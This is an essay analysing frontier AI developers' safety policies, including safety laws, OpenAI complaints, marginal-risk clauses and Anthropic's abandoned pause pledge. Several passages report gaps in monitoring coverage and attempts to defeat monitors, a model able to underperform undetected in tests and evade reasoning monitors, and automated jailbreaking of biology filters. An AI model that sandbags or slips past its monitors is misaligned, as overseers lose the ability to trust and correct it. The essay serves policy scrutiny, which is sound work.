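Anthropic's own figures give some reason to doubt its monitors. One of the main monitors checks a quarter of the coding work in which a model might take a consequential action. A further stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also threw out most of the real problems. People then read around 50 records a week. This process would probably still catch a fault that shows up often, but it might miss one that shows up only once. A METR employee who tried to defeat the monitoring found several new weaknesses, though none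 as serious as those Anthropic already knew about.

Anthropic now had a test of automated research as well as a survey. It built the test from problems that had come up in its own work, leaving out those that Mythos Preview could reliably diagnose. Model 2 found the cause of 62.8% of the remaining problems, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview, and Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its researchers would score about 85%. The test is better evidence than the survey because it can be repeated on later models. But Anthropic was less confident in its overall assessment than before, since its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

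The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the most serious disclosure, which is that the filters were missing from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with them, until April 2026. The 133 million chats average about 400,000 a day. Contractors are a smaller group than the public and more is known about them, so the danger was probably much lower than one would guess from the number of chats.

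Still, the February report listed these filters among Anthropic's protections and rated the risk from known weapons very low while the gap was open. In August the company revised that rating to low. The report's argument was reasonable but one of its facts was wrong, so even a careful reader could not have found the mistake without checking whether the filters were running.

Anthropic found and published this error itself, along with several others that it had no obligation to reveal in such detail. Even thezvi, a severe critic of the arguments, had a higher opinion of the company afterwards. But the Trust had not used its new power to request an outside review of the August report. When the policy came out, Williams and Freund noted that Risk Reports improve transparency but still largely rely on self-reporting. A company that reports its own mistakes deserves some trust, but outsiders can't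 tell how many it missed.

### What the law adds

Three laws make parts of this compulsory. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect at the start of 2026. New York's RAISE Act is due to follow in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives them a recognised way to comply.

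| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Much the same as California | Generally those trained with more than 10^25 operations |
| What the developer publishes | Its framework, and a summary of its risk assessment for each new model | Its framework | Summaries where they help to reduce risk. The full documents go to the EU's AI Office |
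| What it must follow | Its own framework | Its own framework | The AI Act, and its own framework if it has signed the Code |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Numerical limit on risk | None | None | None |

None of the three sets a level of acceptable risk. In America, the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 came closest by banning the release of any model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", but later amendments removed the ban. The EU's Code requires developers to define their own criteria for acceptable risk and not to proceed unless a model meets them. The European Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, a power that does not depend on the developer's promises.

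American law therefore mostly requires companies to keep the commitments in their own safety frameworks. In 2023, a developer could ignore its framework and risk only embarrassment. But because a company can be penalized for breaking a commitment and not for making a vague one, its lawyers have good reason to replace "we will halt" with "we may consider halting". A company can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

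Whether California can enforce one of OpenAI's safety promises may depend on which document contains it. OpenAI has named its Frontier Governance Framework as the document that meets the requirements of California's SB 53. In that framework, OpenAI promises not to release a model whose risk is unacceptable, but makes no similar promise to stop developing one. Its promise to halt development at the Critical level is in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI describes as including practices that go beyond the law. If OpenAI broke that promise, it could argue that it had broken no law, although SB 53 also forbids misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk.

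California's definition of a covered model may also be going out of date. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so some leading models may fall outside the law. The EU's lower threshold should cover them.

### The complaints against OpenAI

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, made the first public accusations under the California law. It said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity, without the safeguards against misaligned models that the Preparedness Framework called for at that level. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods.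 It said its tests and the Safety Advisory Group indicated that this model could not.

OpenAI resolved the clause's ambiguity in its own favour when it had a model ready for release. Its reading may have been what its staff intended when they wrote the clause, but if companies can always resolve ambiguities in their own favour, a duty to follow their own frameworks won't restrain them much.

*OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes a September complaint in which the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the state's AI safety law at least three times that year. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers cyberattack, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and describes three risk tiers for each except manipulation. Yet the company had published no tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6, the final GPT-5.6 or GPT-6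 Astra. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied, and pointed out that it publishes its findings in system cards and that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach.

The omission hardly matters for cyberattack and weapons, because the wording of the top two tiers closely follows OpenAI's High and Critical levels. Anyone who knows that Astra is Critical in cybersecurity can infer that it belongs in tier 3. The framework defines no tiers for manipulation that OpenAI could have published, and it describes the company's approach to manipulation as exploratory.

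OpenAI states in the governance framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of loss of control. The Preparedness Framework covers only part of this risk, under self-improvement. A model belongs in tier 2 if it matches an expert at long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. Astra's ability to underperform undetected in OpenAI's tests is some evidence that it belongs in tier 2. If OpenAI had published Astra's tier, readers would know whether the company considered this evidence sufficient.

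It is less clear whether the omission broke the law. The framework commits OpenAI to reviewing the tiers in every category before it accepts a risk, but elsewhere it says OpenAI uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It also says the results go into a model report, but doesn't promise to publish each tier. OpenAI may have assigned tiers privately. But California requires a published summary of the assessment, and a summary that leaves out one of the four categories is a poor one. The state's attorney general, who enforces the law, could settle the matter by asking for the internal records, but appears to have announced no finding on either complaint by early December 2026.

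If all three alleged violations were proved, OpenAI would face at most $3 million in fines, a trivial amount for the company. A formal finding would matter more as a precedent, because every developer would learn from it how literally the state reads these documents. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that companies are free to choose the rules and only have to follow them.

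### Dissent inside the company

Employees are often the only people who can tell that a published assessment is wrong. Anthropic promises to protect staff who report breaches of its policy and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. SB 53 protects certain employees who report evidence of a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to managers with the power to act on it.

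On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

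Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared. A company must keep some secrets even from evaluators it trusts, and an employee can raise a legitimate concern and still break a reasonable rule. But METR can judge a company's safety claims only if staff will talk to it frankly, and the California law's whistleblower protections do not cover conversations with private evaluators. The three researchers wrote that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If they are right, the people best placed to spot another missing filter will be slower to mention it, whatever the reason for the firings.

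## Competitors and marginal risk

When a developer's model is too dangerous to release, a competitor may already be selling one that is just as dangerous. Whether this should matter depends on whether the developer is supposed to limit absolute risk or marginal risk. Absolute risk is the chance that its own model will cause a catastrophe despite the safeguards. Marginal risk is how much the model raises the total chance of catastrophe, given the models that other developers already have.

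Suppose a model with weak filters would create a 1% chance of a biological attack if it were the only such model. If the developer's limit is 0.5%, the model fails. Now suppose a competitor already sells an equally capable model with equally weak filters, and the same people would use either one for an attack. Releasing the developer's model leaves the chance of an attack at about 1%, so its marginal risk is close to zero. If the 0.5% limit applies to marginal risk, the developer can release the model without improving it.

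The marginal risk argument works only if the dangers from different models overlap. A competitor's faulty model does not make another model any less likely to sabotage its own developer's safety research. Two independent risks of 1% combine to 1.99%, so the second model adds 0.99 percentage points and fails whether the test is absolute or marginal risk. The argument is therefore much stronger for misuse than for loss of control.

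Marginal risk also depends on whether the competitor's model will stay dangerous. Nobody can recall published weights, but a company that runs its model on its own computers might later repair its filters, and attackers would then turn to the model released second. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis by reference to risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Read strictly, "unavoidably" excludes risks that the competitor could still fix.

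### OpenAI's permission to lower safeguards

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a section on marginal risk. It applies if another frontier developer builds or releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could then lower the safeguards it requires in that area of capability, but only if:

- it has rigorously confirmed what the competitor has done
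- the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- it publicly acknowledges the change
- its own safeguards remain more protective than the competitor's, and it shares information to support this claim.

The last condition is easy to meet if the competitor has no safeguards. If the competitor's model answers every question about pathogens, a filter that stops one dangerous request in ten is "more protective". The condition on overall risk, which OpenAI assesses for itself, therefore has to provide most of the restraint. The framework doesn't define a meaningful increase in risk, so a series of small increases could add up.

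Rigorous confirmation would be hard in practice. OpenAI can test the filters on a competitor's public model, but it cannot easily find out how well the competitor monitors its customers. It would know even less about a model the competitor used only internally.

Competitors can also affect OpenAI's decisions without this clause. The Safety Advisory Group considers other companies' models in its ordinary reviews of safeguards. The framework does not specify how much weight those models should get, and the four conditions do not apply to these reviews. The group could therefore accept somewhat weaker safeguards because of a careless competitor, and OpenAI would not have to announce it.

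### Anthropic's conditional promises

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, let it loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". Its example, which Williams and Freund quote, was a "clearly bad actor" advancing so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent, and AI could help prevent it. Under the more permissive second version, Anthropic might lower its protections if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. If Anthropic did so, it would also make the case for regulation to the US government.

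Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy started with strong protections, which the company could lower if competitors were careless. Anthropic now starts with weaker protections and promises to strengthen them if competitors are careful or if it has a clear lead. The table shows the promises in version 3.4, which Anthropic listed as current on 2 December. A "highly capable" model crosses the threshold for automated AI research.

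| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will imminently have a highly capable model, with clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it has the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all competitors who have or will soon have a highly capable model can make such an argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
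| Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Suppose Anthropic and three competitors all have highly capable models, and two of the competitors can make a strong safety argument but the third cannot. The third competitor alone is enough to cancel both of Anthropic's promises to delay, because Anthropic has no clear lead over it and not all competitors are being careful.

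They also do not apply when Anthropic is uncertain about other companies, because they require clear or strong evidence. With Claude Opus 4, by contrast, uncertainty led Anthropic to add protections. But the company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations the table does not cover. It showed such caution in November, when it decided to delay its next training run, a decision Amodei presented as voluntary.

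The promises about highly capable models became more than hypothetical in November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold for automated research, based on what it expected from future models. Five days earlier, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the threshold by mid-July. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at Anthropic and METR leaned towards thinking the models had not.

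Anthropic meets the first half of the condition for a clear lead if the models it expects are imminent. The second half, clear evidence that nobody will soon catch up, looks much harder to meet. Amodei says leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and the LessWrong critique *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) suggests that Anthropic will end up with a lead of less than a month. A company with such a small lead can hardly have that evidence. In the filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold.

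Even if the promise applied, Anthropic would have to delay only while it kept its lead. In the earlier worked example, where a month's work removes 39% of the remaining risk, a three-month lead would allow time to reduce a 2% risk to 0.45%, while a one-month lead would allow time to reduce it only to 1.2%.

Anthropic has separate rules for marginal risk, which apply if it concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry and justifies going ahead partly because its own contribution is small. In its Risk Report, it must then compare its models and protections with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its assessment, and describe any benefits of continuing and its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also give their approval.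 This is a stronger check on who decides than anything in OpenAI's clause, but OpenAI requires its safeguards to remain better than the competitor's, and Anthropic does not.

### Other developers

Google DeepMind set a broader condition in its February 2025 framework. It recommended certain protections for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Unlike OpenAI, it attached no list of conditions to this. It has since published two newer versions of the framework.

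Meta tests whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, which requires comparing it with what is already available. If a competitor released a similar model first, Meta could conclude that its own was below the threshold. Under its 2025 framework, Microsoft considered how much a model added to existing tools, including models with published weights. Under either approach, a company may never have to announce that it is lowering its safeguards, because it can decide that the model does not need them. OpenAI's thresholds for known weapons use the tools available in 2021 as a baseline, so a competitor's release cannot move its models below them.

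### Could a lone pause make the world less safe?

Anthropic based its 2026 rewrite on a collective-action problem, a situation in which companies acting separately get a worse result than they could get by cooperating. Its argument has three steps:

1. The total risk from AI depends on what all developers do.
2. If one developer paused alone, the least careful would set the pace and safety research would suffer.
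3. A lone pause could therefore make the world less safe.

Several developers can each meet a risk limit while their combined risk exceeds it. Suppose four developers each release a model with an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Each meets its own 1% limit, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9%. To keep the combined chance at 1%, each would have to stay at about 0.25%, or 0.13% if there were eight developers. Neither OpenAI's framework nor Anthropic's divides a total risk limit among developers in this way, and a single company couldn't make the others keep to their shares.

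But one company can still reduce the total risk. If one of the four eliminated its own risk, the total would fall from 3.9% to 3.0% even if the other three did nothing. When risks are independent, a developer's safeguards reduce the total by nearly as much when its competitors are careless as when they are careful.

If instead the same attackers would use any of the four models, the risks overlap. If they overlap completely, the total is only 1%, but no company can reduce it alone. Each model adds no risk given the other three, so all four companies could pass a test of marginal risk while the 1% remained. Anthropic's argument best fits this case, but this is also where judging each company by its marginal risk works worst.

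The second step is to predict how competitors would behave. In the example with independent risks, one company's pause increases total risk only if it raises the risk from each of the others by more than a third, to above 1.33%. Suppose the paused company's customers moved to the other three in equal numbers, and risk grew in proportion to users. Total risk would stay the same if all the safeguards were equally good, and would rise if the competitors' were worse. A pause could also do harm by ending safety research that the competitors would have used.

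Safety researchers need access to a strong model, but the company doesn't have to sell the model to give them that access. A company that delays a release can keep studying the model for as long as it can afford to. Stopping training harms research more than delaying a release does, because the company's newest model will eventually stop resembling the ones its competitors are building.

Whether competitors would catch up during a pause depends on how long it lasts and how much work it stops. In *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Ortutay (2026) reports Amodei's estimate that US companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. American companies are only a few months apart, so the leader could lose its place during a three-month halt, but probably not during one of a few weeks. Anthropic's six-week delay affected one large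 training run, while its other research continued. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. If that is right, the delay probably had little effect on either Anthropic's lead or the time the world has to prepare.

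Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened on the day it announced a pause in releasing its next model, and finished the day nearly 16% higher, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). This suggests that a short pause need not be commercially ruinous. The evidence is weak, because rumours that Anthropic had found new ways to defeat encryption were also circulating, and investors might react very differently to a year-long pause.

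A pause by the leading developer might also slow its competitors. Amodei admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". If competitors copy the leader's methods or rush to match its products, they will have less to copy and less reason to rush during the pause.

Anthropic's argument also gives little weight to the possibility that competitors would follow its example, although the company says elsewhere that it has a lot of influence on them. When Anthropic explained its new policy, it credited the original policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Amodei asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in those practices. Even CA23, who calls Anthropic's strategy "deeply flawed", accepts that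 it has probably improved some competitors' safety practices.

Both claims can be true if companies copy practices that are easy to adopt but not those that require a large sacrifice. Publishing a framework takes little effort, while a long pause could lose a company its competitive position. But that sacrifice also makes a pause persuasive. Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic considered the risks serious, and might have prompted action on the collective problem. The pauses by OpenAI in August and Anthropic in November do little to show whether companies copy each other's pauses. Amodei said Anthropic paused to hold itself to a higher standard of safety, but his explanation doesn't show whether OpenAI's example had any effect.

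Lifland agrees with Anthropic that one side cannot solve the problem alone, but draws almost the opposite conclusion. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead over China. He would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the concern is serious, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race, he would resume development but go as slowly as possible without losing the race.

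The third step, that a lone pause could make the world less safe, is reasonable when the most careful company would be halting for a long time while careless ones carry on. It is a poor reason to refuse a delay of a few weeks, or to release a model before its safeguards are ready. The argument also requires Anthropic to seek regulation, since it rests on the premise that companies cannot solve the problem separately. Williams and Freund thought the company was doing less to seek regulation than its argument required. Amodei's November proposals for legislation partly answer that criticism.

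### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, uses game theory to study how competition affects safety. In its model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

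A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a competitor's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

The model has a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know, although s can never exceed 1:

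- If nobody knows any team's skill, including their own, every team chooses s = μ/(ne).
- If each team knows only its own skill, it chooses s = c/(en − e + 1).
- If everyone knows every team's skill, the most skilled team chooses s = Δ/e and wins, where Δ is its lead in skill over the next team.

The last formula holds because a more careful leader would tempt the next team to cut its own precautions and overtake. The table gives the average chance of disaster under these formulas when μ = 2 and e = 1.

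| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 50% | 60% | 61% |
| 8 | 75% | 78% | 78% |

More teams make the race more dangerous here because each has less chance of winning safely, and the leader is likely to have a closer competitor. Information is dangerous because teams can see how much safety they would have to give up to win. Ignorance is always the safest of the three conditions. Which of the other two is worse depends on μ and e.

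Enmity also has a large effect on the risk. With four teams, halving enmity (e) to 0.5 reduces the chances of disaster to 0%, 36% and 39%. If enmity is very low, adding a team can even make the race safer, because the best team in a larger group is likely to be more skilled and can take more precautions without losing its lead.

In this highly simplified model, teams compete for one prize and choose their safety level only once, and only the winner's AI can do harm. In the example of the four developers, by contrast, every company's AI adds to the risk. The teams also cannot make promises that depend on one another's behaviour, as Anthropic tries to do when it offers to match careful competitors.

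Anthropic's promise for when it has a clear lead resembles the choice of the leader in the model, which gives up its advantage for safety but will not fall behind. The model's result on information is a reason to be careful about publishing how capable an AI system is, but not to hide safeguards. The model does not cover cases where teams can check one another's precautions, and conditional promises depend on such checks.

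### Can standards ratchet down?

Competitor clauses could let standards fall one step at a time. Suppose the filters at three companies stop 99%, 95% and 80% of skilled attackers. The company at 95% cites the company at 80% and drops to 85%. The company at 99% then drops to 86%, because it only has to do better than the other two. If the weakest company later falls to 60%, both of the others can lower their standards again.

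OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective prevents two companies from endlessly undercutting each other, but it still lets the least careful company lower the standard. The clause also doesn't require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the competitor improves. Anthropic's promise to copy better safeguards can raise the standard, but it only requires Anthropic to try, and only when the cost is comparable.

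A company that needs such a clause to release its model has a reason to underestimate the model's marginal risk. Williams and Freund raised this problem with Anthropic's old escape clause. They thought it would have encouraged the company to argue that the increase in risk was small even when it wasn't.

The best reply is that safeguards also have drawbacks. If anyone can download an equally capable model with no filters, filters on another company's model will stop few attackers but still turn away some biologists with legitimate questions. OpenAI's conditions should also prevent the worst of the ratchet, since going from blocking 99% of attackers to blocking 86% would let through 14 times as many, which would be hard to describe as no meaningful increase in risk. If OpenAI does lower its safeguards under the clause, it has to say so, which gives governments a chance to respond. Without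 the clause, a company under pressure might weaken its safeguards quietly.

This reply is convincing when the competitor's model is just as capable, permanently available and useful to the same attackers. A leading developer will rarely be in that position with its newest model, because models without safeguards are often months behind. But OpenAI's clause compares capability levels, and models at the same level can differ greatly. A competitor's unguarded model that barely reached High could allow OpenAI to consider weaker safeguards for a much stronger model of its own just below Critical. The clause would be safer if it covered only the specific abilities that the competitor's model already provides and expired when the competitor fixed its safeguards.

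## Whether to bind decisions in advance

A developer has to decide both which rule to adopt and how firmly to commit to it. A company with a fixed limit can keep its discretion, for instance by letting its chief executive raise the limit from 0.5% to 1% on the day of a release. A company with a weighted trade-off can bind itself by publishing its figures for the harm from a catastrophe and the harm from delay, and promising to release on whatever date the formula gives. The two decisions are easy to confuse in Anthropic's case because its February 2026 rewrite both replaced a fixed limit with a weighted trade-off and dropped a promise to pause.

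### Why bind

In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the problem now known as time inconsistency, in which the best plan to announce today may not be the best to carry out later, even if nobody's aims have changed. One of their examples is a government that wants to keep people from living on a flood plain. It should refuse to build flood defences there, but once people have built houses, protecting them is worth the money. People expect this, so they build. If the government could bind itself never to build the defences, the land would stay empty.

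AI safeguards can pose the same problem. Suppose that preparing safeguards during a model's training means a loss of 3 units and removes nearly all the risk. If nobody prepares, releasing the finished model does 20 units of expected harm, while building the safeguards at that stage takes six months and loses 5 units a month, or 30 in total. A sensible manager would therefore release the model. Product teams can foresee this, so they have little reason to give up staff for the preparation, and the expected harm is 20 units. If the company had bound itself to wait, the teams would have prepared and the total loss would have been 3 units. The threat to wait is valuable because it makes teams prepare, but people tend not to believe such threats because carrying them out would be a mistake.

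A published rule also lets outsiders check whether a developer followed it. If a developer has promised not to release a model until its filters survive 300 hours of attack, anyone who learns that they failed after 40 hours can object to releasing it. If the developer decides case by case, critics can only say that they would have decided differently. Employees benefit too, because holding a superior to a published promise is easier than winning an argument about risk a week before a launch.

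### Why keep discretion

Developers who write rules early know little about the systems those rules will have to cover. Anthropic recalls that language models were "essentially chat interfaces" when it wrote its first policy in 2023, but that by 2026 they could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks. The company had to guess which protections the later systems would need, and some of its guesses were wrong.

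A rigid rule can then require something pointless. In the example above, suppose the preparation succeeds with probability q, and that if it fails the company still has to wait the six months. The average loss from binding is now 33 − 30q units, compared with 20 under discretion, so binding is worthwhile only if q is above about 43%. By this reasoning, a developer should bind itself to safeguards that are difficult but probably achievable, but not to ones that nobody knows how to build.

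A rule may also do little to constrain a company that can rewrite it. The company then has some of the drawbacks of rigidity, because staff follow the letter of the policy, but it doesn't convince anyone that it will keep its word. But even such a rule takes some effort to change. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy, began arguing for the changes in February 2025 and needed a year to get them through.

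### Anthropic's pause pledge

In 2023, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes this original pledge in his post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The table shows how the pledge changed in the versions that affected it most.

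| Version | Promise about pausing | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause or delay whenever the required safeguards are not ready | Exception only for an "extreme emergency" |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a competitor passes a threshold without equivalent ones |
| 2.1, March 2025 | As before | Anthropic no longer has to define the tests for the next safety level before it reaches the current one |
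| 3.0, February 2026 | Delay only for highly capable models, in two competitive situations | The general pledge is gone |
| 3.1, April 2026 | As in 3.0 | Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases |

The March 2025 change had already weakened the pledge before the rewrite, though it attracted less attention. Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic employee, had once told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear", partly because the company had to work out, by the time it reached the third safety level, what would stop it from going further. Anthropic reached that level in May 2025, with the fourth still largely undefined. A promise to pause until safeguards meet a standard has little force while nobody has written the standard, and OpenAI's halt clause had the same weakness in the case of Astra.

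Even so, the pledge was still the official position, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by restating it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed the pledge and kept only the promises to delay that depend on competitors. Anthropic considered keeping the old structure by defining the higher levels so loosely that it was sure to comply, but decided that this would undermine the policy's intended spirit.

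Five weeks later, Anthropic made explicit in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) that it could also pause in other circumstances. Anthropic described the changes as mostly clarifications, and this one hardly altered its obligations, since version 3.0 had never forbidden a pause. The phrase "strongly consider" commits the company to thinking about a pause, and Anthropic kept that wording in version 3.4.

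### What replaced it

The main replacements for the pledge are the Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Anthropic says these goals are "not hard commitments" and promises to grade its own progress in public. It may change the goals, but says it will try not to make them less ambitious just because it has failed to meet them.

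By 19 October 2026, five of the goals Anthropic set in February were no longer on its list. The company keeps the old wording in an archive, *Previous goals* (2026), so readers can compare what it promised with what it did.

| Goal | Target date | Anthropic's own verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and begin ambitious security research projects | 1 April 2026 | Met by 2 April. It moved the first deadline within one project from May to September, then "broadly achieved" it |
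| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Met on 29 March. It decided in May not to set a follow-up goal |
| Publish proposals for governing advanced AI | 1 July 2026 | Met by 8 July |
| Find jailbreaks better than its paid outside testers do | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October 2026 |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's constitution, its published account of how Claude should behave | 1 October 2026 | Partly carried out, then retired |

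The jailbreak goal shows the Roadmap at its best because Anthropic said in advance what it would compare, which makes the result informative. Its automated system tried to get eight questions past three generations of biology filters, as outsiders had tried to do earlier. The system matched the best human entry in one of the 24 combinations of question and filter and beat it in the other 23. It took a day or two, while the outsiders had weeks or months.

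The constitution goal went less well. In the Roadmap's log, Anthropic (2026) admits it tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it had intended. It also stopped routinely checking samples of its training data, because the checks found nothing that its existing reviews had missed. Stopping may be a sensible use of staff, but the checks could still have caught problems in a later model.

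The postponed security project is a fair example of the case for discretion. Anthropic moved people from it to general security improvements, which it expected to do more good sooner. A binding deadline would have kept them on the less useful work. But a company that had simply fallen behind could give the same explanation, and a reader of the log could not tell the difference.

Some goals are also nearly impossible to miss. One is for Anthropic to publish, by 15 January 2027, either a proposal on the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided not to. If Anthropic misses a Roadmap goal, it has to give an awkward written explanation, but no model is affected. Under the old pledge, unfinished safeguards would in principle have stopped a release.

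### The defence

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan relied mainly on the argument about competitors. In remarks to TIME quoted by Futurism, he said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training models while others were "blazing ahead". He denied that the company was making a U-turn.

Much of Karnofsky's defence would apply even to a company with no competitors. He argues that the pledge damaged Anthropic's judgement of its own models, because declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced the company to pause, at great cost and, in his view, with little public benefit. He does not think this led Anthropic to unreasonable conclusions, but he says he felt enormous pressure to find that the models fell short of the thresholds.

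Binding decisions in advance has the drawback of giving developers a reason to understate risks, though any rule with consequences creates a similar incentive. A factory that must close if its emissions exceed a limit has a reason to misread the meter, and the usual remedy is to have someone else read it. Anthropic instead made the consequences milder, which reduces the temptation to understate risks but also makes measuring them less useful.

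Karnofsky also thinks the higher standards were out of reach. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing those thresholds within two years, and the old policy implied that the company would by then have to protect its models from state-backed hackers. RAND describes its highest level of security as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have complied only by stopping, possibly for years. In terms of the earlier example, q was close to zero. He concludes that goals work best when they are ambitious and achievable.

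Karnofsky adds that a pledge can take effect at an unhelpful moment. Anthropic hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but it could not tell clearly when it had crossed one. By 2026 its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. It could not show that the risk was high either, even after supporting a long laboratory trial. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Karnofsky expects a company that pauses while the risk is this uncertain to look alarmist and encourage its competitors. The argument is weaker for short pauses, since OpenAI slowed its work on Astra while it was still unsure about the threshold.

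Karnofsky himself helped popularise commitments of this type. A critic in the discussion *responsible scaling policy v3* cites his 2024 paper on if-then commitments as evidence that his view has changed. Karnofsky replies that he always regarded the 2023 policy as a first draft, and that he would have proposed something far less ambitious if he had known people would treat it as sacred.

### The critics

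Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but became more positive as they studied it. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and actually paused, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it openly and explained why. Williams and Freund preferred the last option because it was more honest than keeping a commitment that Anthropic would not follow in practice. They were calm partly because they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

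A fourth option was to keep a narrower pledge. Anthropic could have promised never to release a model that can help make known biological weapons unless its existing filters were in place. It did promise to maintain those filters, but as Williams and Freund point out, it is unclear whether the company would pause if it could not keep even its remaining promises.

They also feared that other developers would use the change as an excuse. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported in July that companies were retreating from their pledges, but it does not show that Anthropic caused this. The report behind the story, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), also says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed their bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026.

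Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic was right to announce the change early if it was not going to keep the pledge, but he objects that people had relied on it. Oliver Habryka, whom he quotes at length, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them in advance, and that they were ready to pause if they could not keep out state-backed hackers. Such assurances helped the company recruit people who worried about AI and fend off critics. Habryka nevertheless calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks abandoning it was correct. He and Mowshowitz want Anthropic to face consequences for breaking the promise, rather than to keep it.

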